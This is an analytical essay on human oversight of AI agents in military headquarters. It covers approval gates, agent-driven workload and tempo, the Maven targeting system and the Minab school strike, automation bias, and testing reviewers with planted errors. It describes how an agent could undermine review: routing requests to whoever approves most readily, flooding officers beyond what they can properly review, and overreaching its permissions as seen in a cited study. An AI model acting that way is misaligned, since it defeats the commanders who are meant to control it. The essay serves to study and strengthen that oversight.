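| Take a sensor off another job | Watch officer | The sensor stays on its job |
| Move a unit with no task in the plan | Logistics officer, by veto | The unit moves after an hour |
| Move a unit with a task in the plan | Operations officer | The unit stays, and the request goes to a deputy |
| Change priorities between crossings | Commander | The old priorities stand |
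| Strike the column | Commander | No strike, and the request expires |
| Intercept an incoming missile | Air defence crew, within limits the commander has set | The system fires within those limits |

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, calls on Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal engagement decisions. Like weapons directives, such a law would apply most directly to the last two rows. It would probably leave decisions about the screening unit and the sensors to the headquarters, although a mistake with either could also get people killed.

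ARI accepts that autonomy is valuable when communications fail, but argues that the technical fragility of current AI models is most dangerous in the same conditions. Lost communications also make it especially difficult to choose a default for unanswered requests. If silence counts as consent, an enemy can get every pending request approved by jamming the link between the agent and the officer, but if it counts as refusal, the same jamming can stop the force from acting. The Tornado battery had poor communications even without enemy interference, so a headquarters should plan for silence.

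A commander can consent in advance to a class of actions within a stated area and until a stated time, as in the air defence row. This is a real human decision, but only about the rule, and the software still determines whether a particular radar track falls under it. The Tornado board's criticism of the broad missile criteria applies here, because the value of advance consent depends on how well it describes the actions it covers.

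For other gates, an unanswered request should pass to a named deputy after a set time and then to the next headquarters. The agent should not choose whom to ask, because it could start sending requests to whoever approves most readily. Approvals also need an expiry time. An officer's approval at 02:00 of a strike on a column in open country should not cover a strike at 02:40, when the vehicles may have reached a village.

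Unlike gates on force, gates on information should generally open by default. If the agent holds back a report about the vehicles while it waits for a second sensor, the report should still go to the staff by a set deadline, marked as unconfirmed. Otherwise the officer won't know the report exists and so cannot object to the delay.

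## How software comes to set operational tempo

An officer whose approval an agent needs can refuse any single request, but may have no say over how many requests arrive in an hour. If the agent sends more requests than officers can properly review, it changes the pace of the whole headquarters without exceeding its permissions.

### Tempo and task speed

Operational tempo is the rate at which a force completes full cycles of observing, deciding and acting, and its benefit depends on how fast the opponent completes them. Six cycles a day is fast against an enemy that completes four but slow against one that completes ten.

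Speeding up one task may do little to increase the tempo. Suppose a response to the column at the river takes four hours: an hour to collect reports, an hour to prepare options, half an hour for the lawyer and the commander to consider them, and ninety minutes for aircraft to arrive. An agent that prepares the options in one minute makes that task 60 times faster, but the response still takes just over three hours.

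The delay can also move to another part of the operation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that Maven has made Army artillery so much more responsive that units will quickly run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too.

When a headquarters handles many items at once, its slowest stage limits how many it completes in an hour. If staff prepare 20 options an hour and officers can review 40, preparation is the limit. If an agent then prepares 60 an hour, review becomes the limit, and the reviewers come under pressure to speed up.

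### How an agent sets the workload

Officers using a decision-support tool control their own workload because they request more options only when they are ready to consider them. An agent that produces options unprompted takes away this control. The number of options it produces depends on how often it scans, how large a change must be to count as significant, and how much the situation is changing. An engineer who makes it scan more often could therefore double the officers' work without anyone having decided that they should work faster.

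In a hypothetical example, four officers separately review an agent's recommendations. Each review takes six minutes, so together they clear 40 an hour. If the agent sends 60 an hour, the backlog grows by 20 an hour and reaches 60 after three hours. A recommendation that arrives then waits 90 minutes while the officers clear the 60 ahead of it.

To avoid a backlog, *n* officers who receive *a* items an hour can spend at most 60*n*/*a* minutes on each.

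| Arrivals per hour | Backlog after three hours at six minutes each | Wait for a new item | Review time that would prevent a backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 6 minutes |
| 60 | 60 | 90 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 240 | 600 | 15 hours | 1 minute |

The officers can let the queue grow, review each item faster or approve items in bulk. The headquarters could also add officers, but it would need six for 60 items an hour and 24 for 240, and it may have bought the agent to save staff.

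If the queue of items waiting for an officer grows, the force acts on old information. Vehicles moving at 20 km/h cover 30 km during a 90-minute wait, so a faster agent can make the headquarters slower to respond to what is on the road. Reviewing the most urgent items first shortens the wait for those, but officers may never see the items at the bottom, and the agent will probably do the ranking.

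Faster review lets more errors through. Suppose 2% of the recommendations a headquarters reviews are wrong, and its officers catch 80% of the errors when they have six minutes per item but only 40% when they have one. At the slower pace of 40 items an hour, about one error gets through every six hours. At the faster pace of 240 items an hour, nearly three get through every hour, an 18-fold increase for six times the output.

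Bulk approval is worse under the same assumptions. If the officers review 40 of the 240 items properly and approve the other 200 unread, about four errors get through each hour.

Delays also begin before arrivals reach 40 an hour, because items come in bursts. If arrivals and review times vary at random, the Erlang C queueing formula gives an average wait of 3 minutes at 30 arrivals an hour, 12 minutes at 36 and 27 minutes at 38. Reviewers who are busy almost all the time look efficient but have little spare capacity for a surge. An enemy could cause a surge by putting out decoys, each of which generates a recommendation to review.

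Approvals can also create more work, because someone has to assess the result of each strike or move. If 30 items an hour come from outside and every two approvals lead to one new item on average, the officers have to clear 60 an hour to keep up (30 + 15 + 7.5 and so on).

### Maven and Operation Epic Fury

The best-known evidence on the pace of AI-assisted operations concerns Maven Smart System, which people mostly use for decision support. It shows the effects of software that speeds up targeting, but not of agents that generate work unprompted.

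The comparison between 20 people in 2022 and 2,000 in 2003 comes from a 2024 analysis by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and CSET, the research centre that also published Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's paper. It measures staffing, and a headquarters could cut its staff that much while keeping the same tempo, though each person would then be responsible for a hundred times as many targets. The corps also needed time to reach that result. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that its first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well.

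The US military used AI on a much larger scale in Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. Unnamed sources in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) said that tools such as Anthropic's language model Claude also sifted data to flag potential targets. Part of the time saved came from replacing manual transfers between systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that people used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems, a job that Maven now handles in one workflow.

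Estimates of how much the software sped up targeting are much less well supported than the fact that the military used Maven. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity’s Last Order*, writes that Maven made targeting five times faster and that Claude added another tenfold increase. He takes the first figure from a book about Project Maven and gives no source for the second. He also writes that the campaign included more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 14 an hour.

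The first day was about three times as intense, with more than 1,000 targets hit in 24 hours. Software is unlikely to explain the difference, because Maven was available throughout. The first day benefited from advance planning and followed a political order. Officials involved in a Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Bloomberg's account appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

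If those officials are right, people set the tempo and Maven made it achievable. Software still plays an important part, because a staff that needs hours to prepare a target list can tell its superiors that they are asking for too much, but it can no longer make that argument once the list takes minutes.

### The 36% claim for Thunderforge

Thunderforge, a planning project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is closer to an agent. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it would automate staff processes, help draft plans and run AI wargames of alternative courses of action. Its main contractor, Scale AI, announced that the first users would be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, and that Thunderforge's agents would always work under human oversight.

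The company also says that agents will run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test courses of action. In the morning, a planning staff could find more options than it has time to read, or fewer if the simulations eliminate the weak ones. The outcome depends largely on how many options the designers let the agents pass on.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) repeats a claim that planning teams using such tools completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output at least as good. Control groups would make this a better test than the Maven comparison. However, the item attributes the test only to "a leading defense research organization", and it does not give the number of teams or explain who judged quality. The item also describes a Scale AI eBook for senior military leaders, so the figure may have come from the vendor's promotional material. The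 claim is weak evidence unless the organisation publishes the test under its own name.

Even if the figure is right, it covers only mission analysis, the stage of planning in which a staff works out what its task requires before developing options. If that stage normally takes a quarter of the planning time, shortening it by 36% makes the whole plan ready 9% sooner.

### The September 2026 hearing

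On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives heard testimony on whether people can still verify targets as fast as software proposes them. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from research institutes and human rights groups and none from the Pentagon or its contractors.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that AI in Ukraine had cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes. She doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that a compressed kill chain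 makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment was more cautious about blaming AI, which he said can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. He asked how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. That question is central because the testimony gave good reasons to worry but no measurement of how often errors get past hurried reviewers, and only the armed forces have the records to produce one.

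### The Minab school strike

Much of the hearing stemmed from a strike on the first day of Epic Fury, when Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, while UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died.

The site was recognisable as a school from public evidence. The land had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but satellite images show a wall separating the school from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

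The claims about AI come from anonymous officials. Those who spoke to Bloomberg said that the site entered Maven still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility and emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Their account leaves it unclear whether Maven or its users made the recommendation. They also said that preparing target lists used to take hours but now mostly took several minutes, and that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale information. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

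Three sources gave CNN a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in one program and the staff expected them in another. If there was only one program, the accounts conflict on whether the software never gave a warning or someone chose to ignore it.

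No published evidence shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes. Defense Secretary Hegseth's statement to senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions" could be accurate even if the staff had too little time to notice the playground.

More time alone would not necessarily have saved the school, because its classification had been wrong for years before the war. Bloomberg reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. A slow review that consulted only the main database would have repeated the error.

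Checking the targets against recent imagery would have been more useful, and it was probably feasible. If each check took 30 minutes, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in ten hours. Central Command's civilian-harm team, which might have done some of this work, had been cut from ten people to one. According to the officials, the team did not review the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision not to involve it in planning and operations.

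If Maven saved the staff hours of preparing lists, they could have used that time for such checks. Instead, the pressure to strike so many targets at once seems to have taken up the time. Software could also have done some of the checking. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind targets, and that the function has already caught some anomalies.

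The Pentagon's report could settle several of these points, but officials intend to delay it until after the November midterms at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

### The case for machine speed

Advocates of speed base their case on what an adversary might do. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but that the decision cycle still runs at human speed if a person makes the decision. If an adversary removes that person, the article argues, the adversary's cycle becomes orders of magnitude faster, and human review can become a disadvantage.

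The article's strongest example is cyber defence. It cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker maintained by cybersecurity researchers, which measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That time fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025 and to less than a day in 2026. The tracker projects that the time will fall to one hour before the end of 2026 and to one minute by 2028.

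A defender who takes an hour to review a patch uses about 4% of the available time if attackers need a day, and all of it if they need an hour. The argument for automatic patching gets stronger as attacks get faster, although the figures for an hour and a minute are projections. An average time to the first attack anywhere also overstates the danger to any one network, which may not be the first target. A faulty patch can take down the system it was meant to protect. But the defender can usually reverse it, and the damage falls mainly on the defender's own network. Automatic patching within limits is a reasonable response when attackers are that fast.

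Those conditions are much rarer for strikes, and the article does not call for a rush to full autonomy in lethal decisions. An opponent that doesn't require human approval acts sooner, but the advantage may be modest. Removing the half-hour for the lawyer and the commander would shorten the four-hour response at the river by 12.5%. The 90-minute wait in the queue is three times as long, and sending the officers fewer and better recommendations would eliminate it while still leaving them to review strikes. Missile defence is the clear exception, because a review can take up most of the time before impact.

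Acting sooner also helps only if the action is right. A force that fires first at decoys wastes its missiles and reveals its launchers. The article's claim about opponents is also partly conditional, since they "may not accept the same ceiling" on speed.

Lacey goes further and argues that any military that insists on keeping people in or on the loop will lose. However, this claim depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning models that match or exceed people at every cognitive task, and concerns conflicts beyond 2030. His argument is a reason to plan for that possibility, but it does not justify removing reviewers from the systems a headquarters has now.

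### The case for being able to slow down

In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) argue that commanders are valuable partly because they can adjust the pace of decisions and action. They worry that systems built for speed will fall into cycles of action and reaction that escalate beyond human control, particularly if an adversary has similar systems. They support these claims with reasoning rather than data.

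The Washington hearing opened with an example of a useful pause. In Kirkuk in 2004, Army squad leader Nick Ellison met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire, and the men turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

One story cannot show that waiting is usually right. Ellison does not seem to have waited long for the extra piece of evidence that changed his decision. A pause is valuable when it is likely to produce such evidence and the chance to act will remain, but it has little value when a missile is about to hit.

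Speed alone does not cause escalation either. Suppose two automated systems respond to each other once a minute, each time with 10% more force than the last move. After an hour, the response is about 300 times as strong as the first move (1.1⁶⁰ ≈ 304). If each response uses 10% less force instead, the force has fallen almost to zero by then. Whether the exchange grows depends on the rule for responding. Speed determines how long people have to notice and stop it, since the same 60 moves would take two months at one move a day.

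This makes Annett and Giordano's worry most serious when neither side knows the other's rule. A commander can inspect their own system and limit its responses, but has to guess how the opponent's system will react. A limit on how often the commander's system may act, or on how much force it may use before a person reviews the exchange, would protect against a wrong guess. It would also restrict the defense if the opponent really were attacking.

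### Who may set a maximum rate

The maximum rate at which an agent presents items for review determines how much scrutiny each one gets, so the commander should set it. In many systems, an engineer could in practice change that rate by adjusting how often the agent scans or how many results it returns. Those settings need the same control as an escalation threshold.

The commander could first set the minimum time for a proper review, then calculate the maximum rate from the number of officers on duty. At six minutes per item, four officers can clear 40 items an hour. The limit should be lower, perhaps 36, to keep waiting times reasonable during bursts, and should fall to about 27 when one officer goes off duty. Incoming missiles and other immediate threats need a separate route, because they cannot wait behind supply requests.

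One way to slow the system is to have the agent send officers fewer items while it keeps scanning at full speed. It could combine ten reports about one column of vehicles into a single recommendation, update it until an officer reviews it, and withdraw it if the vehicles turn back. The officers would then see current information at a pace they could manage. They would not see items below the cut-off, some of which will matter, so the staff still need to be able to look those items up and check a random sample.

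Slowing the actions means that some opportunities will disappear. It may also require people the headquarters no longer has. A headquarters that has cut its targeting staff from 2,000 to 20 cannot return to the old way of working when a commander loses confidence in the software. To keep the option of slowing down, the force has to retain enough trained reviewers to operate at the slower pace, which reduces the staff savings.

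Incentives also discourage slowing down. If a commander slowed Agent Network to allow better checks, its monthly figures on shortened operational cycles would look worse, unless the project also reported how many errors the checks caught.

A maximum rate also has to hold when superiors demand more speed, as the administration reportedly did in Epic Fury. A commander with an agreed minimum review time can at least explain what such a demand involves. Four officers who each review one target every six minutes need 25 hours for 1,000 targets. To halve that time, a superior can send four more officers, remove 500 targets or order three-minute reviews, and the order should record which option was chosen.

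## Whether human approval keeps the system in a supporting role

An officer who has only three minutes per target still gives the approval, and officials often treat that approval as proof that the software has a supporting role. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person approves every consequential act.
2. Whoever approves an act decides it.
3. Therefore the system only supports decisions.

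The Pentagon relies on a similar argument when it says commanders stay in charge of every decision that Agent Network informs. The argument is attractive because anyone can check it by looking for the approval step.

### Which acts a person approves

Whether the first premise is true depends on what counts as consequential. If only the use of force counts, the premise may well be true, but it does not cover the filtering and reordering that an agent does beforehand. If those steps also count, the premise would be false for any useful agent, because a person who approved every query and every discarded report would be doing the agent's work.

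Even if both premises are true, human approval does not necessarily keep the system in a supporting role. Suppose the agent narrows 20 possible courses of action to three and the commander picks one. The agent has ruled out 17 options and the commander two. This count exaggerates the agent's share of the decision if most of the 17 were hopeless, as they may have been, but the agent still made some of the choices before the commander made the last one.

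### What an approver needs

The second premise is formally true, because everyone accepts the approving officer's authority over that choice, but it is less clear whether it is true in practice. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* (2025) asks whether control is meaningful if an operator approves a targeting decision without being able to understand the reasoning behind it. A practical test is whether the officer would have refused the recommendation if it had been wrong; if not, the agent made the decision.

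Drawing on research into how people supervise machines, Richard and colleagues set out what an operator needs in order to pass that test:

- a working understanding of the system, including what it is likely to do next and where it performs badly;
- awareness of the situation;
- authority to intervene;
- time to act before the harm occurs.

If one of these is missing, the other three can be ineffective. In Hawley's account of the 2003 loss of an F/A-18, the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready status had the authority but did not expect one to fire without a further order.

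Agents are harder for operators to understand because their behaviour can change without a software update. An officer can learn how a fixed alarm behaves in a few shifts, but an agent with persistent memory may respond differently to the same column a month later. Explanations help only partly. Richard and colleagues report that showing operators more of a system's workings tends to improve their awareness and performance. But some displays add to operators' mental load, and explanations can increase over-reliance by making a recommendation sound more plausible.

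People who monitor a process are less aware of what is happening than people who carry it out, because they take in information more passively. They notice failures later and need time to understand the situation before they can step in. With an agent, much of what the officer knows about the situation also comes from the system the officer is supposed to supervise. If the agent never queried the patrol reports about the ford, the officer may have a confident but mistaken view of the situation.

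A commander who must approve a strike may still not control the steps that lead up to it. By the time the request for approval arrives, sub-agents may already have reserved aircraft and redirected drones, and refusing the strike does not return the drones to where they were. The commander also needs the power to stop the agent and reverse its actions.

A fast agent most obviously takes away the time people need for review. Richard and colleagues cite research on remote supervision in which available time was consistently one of the strongest predictors of how well people took over, and often mattered more than experience. Assigning an experienced reviewer may therefore help little if they still have only one minute for each item.

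Many agents now in use reduce this strain by running only briefly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of deployed systems in 26 domains, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A supervisor would have much more to reconstruct after a planning agent had run overnight.

### Losing track while monitoring

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation in fields such as aviation and process control. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given function or also performed a later one, such as recommending an action after analysing data. The researchers ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation and used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently the results rose or fell with rank, on a scale from −1 (always falls) to 1 (always rises).

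| Outcome | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a failure | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help when it worked normally and hurt when it failed. Tau measures how consistent an effect is, not how large, so these figures do not show how much worse people performed. The result for situation awareness also only just reached statistical significance. The harm seemed most likely once a system moved from analysing information to selecting an action, which an agent already does when it recommends courses of action.

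A more recent experiment, reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. People did a simulated air traffic control task in which the automation sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, and those with less automation resolved the missed conflicts faster than those with more. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a literature review, calls the general problem an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

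Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like the 18 in the meta-analysis can predict performance in complex work, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Their objection is fair, since an officer in a headquarters can telephone a colleague and a participant at a laboratory console usually can't. But it applies equally to experiments with reassuring results, so it doesn't support the claim that human approval works.

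In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants identified targets significantly more accurately when the automation acted with their consent or subject to their veto than when they worked manually. Removing the software to keep people alert could therefore cause more errors than it prevents.

### Following and rejecting AI advice

Automation bias is easier to measure when people answer once alone and again after receiving advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries this way. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was correct or incorrect at random.

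Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people least familiar with AI had a 19% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 29% at middling familiarity and fell to 22% at the highest. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These figures are weaker evidence of automation bias than they look, because they include people who changed their answer after good advice. Participants also had little to lose by taking advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5.

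In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. In trials with wrong advice alone, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

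This is encouraging for the armed forces, and so is the cadets' response to information about testing. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. But the two surveys took place three years apart, and the experiment could not show whether military training caused the difference between them. The cadets also judged single pictures rather than a night's worth of recommendations.

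Kahn and colleagues report that under-trust was much more common than over-trust, with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they selected cases in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, yet the 516 cadet trials almost match the expected total for all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 0.44 ≈ 519). If the count includes rounds in which the cadet and the algorithm already agreed, cadets who started with the right answer and kept it would be counted as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

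Trusting software too little can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Training headquarters officers only to be suspicious of software could make this kind of error more likely.

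The advice in both experiments was wrong about half the time, far more often than a force would knowingly accept in a system it fielded. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The experiments may therefore understate how often officers would accept a reliable agent's rare mistakes.

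### Overseeing agents

People who oversee an agent have to judge finished work that may contain many decisions they never saw. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that caused a visible failure, or had a defect that passed the available checks.

Participants easily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it. A wrong assumption in a military plan resembles a silent defect, since nothing fails until units begin to carry out the plan.

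Human approval still stops many bad actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's actions as they came up allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40%) and blocked the rest. That is much better than having no approval step, but it would be a poor record for strikes.

In an analysis of the first 94 participants, permission rules that participants wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval. Only 16 participants wrote rules, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about commanders consenting in advance to a whole class of actions.

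*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents while they work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) offers some support, citing several systems that performed better with a person steering them than on their own. But this supervision takes extra attention, and nobody can follow every step, so a headquarters would have to choose a few points during planning at which an officer examines the agent's assumptions.

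An agent's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

These experiments on agents show that confidence and a visible approval step are weak evidence of careful review. Because they involved civilian tasks, they cannot establish how often a trained officer would miss an error in a military plan.

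### Commanders have always relied on staffs

The best reply to this is that commanders have never seen all the information themselves. Staff officers choose which reports to pass on, and they develop the options and decide how to present them. A general who approves a plan after a twenty-minute briefing may understand little of the fuel calculations behind it. Nobody thinks this puts the logistics officer in command of the division, so it seems unfair to demand more understanding from a commander who relies on an agent.

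The comparison with a commander's staff shows that influence over a decision does not by itself take command away from the commander. But it doesn't justify the official argument that human approval keeps the system in a supporting role, because staff officers also make many decisions themselves, sometimes in the commander's name. Armies train, select and supervise them accordingly. If an agent is like a staff, a headquarters should treat it as having delegated decision rights and apply comparable controls.

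One such control is the commander's ability to ask an intelligence officer what the report left out, who disagreed and how sure the officer is. An agent can also answer these questions, at any hour and without fear of displeasing a superior. But its answer is more generated text, which may sound reasonable without describing what actually produced the recommendation. People also invent reasons after the fact, so the difference is one of degree. However, a commander who has worked with an officer for a year knows when that officer tends to bluff, and can ask a colleague who saw the same reports.

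Staff officers can also lose their posts or face discipline for careless work, which gives them a reason to check it and raise doubts before the plan goes out. An agent has no career to lose, though the people who built, configured and approved it do. Their legal responsibility is a separate matter. The comparison with a staff works only if a headquarters names someone to answer for how the agent filters and frames information, as the chief of staff answers for how the officers do.

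Jensen and Strohmeyer want smaller staffs built around AI, but they also want people to verify the agents' recommendations and take over if networks fail. These aims conflict to some extent. Removing officers who did routine work leaves fewer people to question the agents or disagree with each other, and the remaining officers will get less practice at the work they may suddenly have to take over.

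### Three valid plans that do not fit together

Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical planning agent that assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to separate sub-agents. Replacing a staff with such an agent can also remove much of the checking that the staff did. Each sub-agent can return a plan that is sound on its own but relies on different assumptions from the others about where units will be and when.

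At the river, for example, the sub-agents might plan to use an artillery battery as follows:

| Sub-agent | Its plan | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Deliver shells to the battery at 04:00 | The battery stays where it is |
| Strike | Fire on the northern crossing at 04:30 | The battery moves closer at 02:00 |
| Collection | Watch the crossing with a drone until 04:00 | The strike takes place at 03:30 |

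Each plan would work if its assumption were true. Together, the plans send the shells to an empty field and leave nobody watching the crossing when the battery is due to fire, so nobody would notice if civilians had arrived. Testing any one sub-agent alone would miss the fault, because it appears only when the plans are combined.

The planning agent may also miss the conflict if the sub-agents report in ordinary language, because "the battery will have its shells before the strike" and "the battery will be in range" do not contradict each other. The commander then sees a plan that looks consistent and, even with full authority and plenty of time, may approve it without knowing about the conflict.

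In a human staff, the logistics officer would probably have called the battery to arrange the delivery and learned that it was about to move. The call would have caught the error only as a by-product, which makes such checks easy to lose. Someone who automates the call because it looks like routine coordination also removes a safeguard that isn't on any list of safeguards. Richard and colleagues make the same point about their planning agent.

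They offer this as an illustration and have no measurements of how often staff conversations catch such errors. Human staffs also produce plans that clash. Software could do better on the simplest conflicts. If every sub-agent had to enter each unit's position and time in fixed fields, a program could compare all the plans at once and find the battery listed in two places. Ten sub-agents would produce 45 pairs of plans, which a program could easily compare but people would find tedious. But the program could compare only the assumptions that someone had thought to include as fields. If two plans differed on whether a track would be dry enough for lorries, an officer who knew the ground would still have to notice.

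### What an approval rate can and cannot show

A headquarters that wants to know whether human approval is a real check on its system will probably start by counting approvals. Richard and colleagues warn that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes routine. They also argue that if people approve almost all of a system's recommendations, the system has effectively taken over the decision. This goes a little too far, because a careful officer with an excellent agent would also approve nearly everything.

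Two invented headquarters, each with 1,000 recommendations and a 99% approval rate, show the problem:

| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 9 | 10 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 1 | 0 |
| Total approved | 990 | 990 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 1 | 90 |

The two headquarters have identical approval rates, but the second approves 90 times as many errors. Setting a target for the approval rate would not help either, because a reviewer ordered to reject at least 5% could meet the quota by refusing 50 recommendations at random.

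Planting known errors distinguishes a careful reviewer from an inattentive one. Suppose someone secretly adds 50 faulty recommendations to each reviewer's queue over several weeks. The careful reviewer rejects 45 of them and the inattentive one rejects 5. The 95% confidence intervals for their true detection rates are about 78–97% and 3–22%, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

The result also gives a rough estimate of how many errors the agent made. If the second reviewer catches about 10% of errors and found 10 real ones, there were probably about 100. This estimate is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for the detection rate allows for anywhere from about 46 to 300 errors. It also assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

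The main weakness of testing reviewers with planted errors is that people can plant only the errors they can imagine. A reviewer might catch every decoy and still miss three plans that do not fit together. Reviewers may also become more alert if they suspect a test. A reviewer who rejects everything would score 50 out of 50, so the headquarters also has to count the good recommendations that the reviewer refuses. A planted strike must never be carried out, so the control loop has to block it even if the reviewer approves it, and remove it from the agent's memory and from everyone's picture of the battle.

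A reviewer who scores 5 out of 50 is not necessarily lazy. The headquarters could repeat the test with six minutes per item instead of one. If the score rises sharply, the reviewer needed more time. If it stays low, the headquarters could provide the original radar tracks and photographs with the recommendation, then train the reviewer on how the agent tends to fail. If none of this helps, the reviewer cannot detect those errors, and requiring the reviewer's approval will not stop them.

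## What testing can show before and after fielding

When reviewers cannot catch an agent's errors, a force has to rely on tests to learn how often the agent makes them. Testers watch the agent for a few weeks in conditions they set up, but a commander then uses it for months in situations the enemy helps determine. An *assurance case* sets out why the test results should hold for that later use. It consists of a claim that the system is acceptable for a stated purpose, relevant evidence, and an argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

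### One claim about the river crossings

The claim might be that the agent reports at least 95% of military columns to the watch officer within ten minutes. Testers stage or replay 60 columns, and the agent reports every one in time. An agent with a true rate of 95% would have less than a 5% chance of doing this (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so the test is good evidence for the claim, but only for columns like those tested.

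Applying the results from the test columns to the next real one requires assumptions. These might be that the test columns resembled the ones the enemy sends, that each trial was independent of the others, and that the agent at the river is still the system that was tested. If the enemy starts moving lorries in twos and threes, the test report remains accurate but no longer supports the claim about real columns.

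Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak part of the case for agents. A project can state clear claims, collect plenty of evidence and meet every procedural requirement without anyone examining whether the evidence applies to the fielded system. They also separate testing and evaluation from the decision to field, which an authority outside the test organisation usually makes. That authority also weighs need, cost and schedule, so it might reasonably field an agent that reports 90% of columns if the current staff report 70%.

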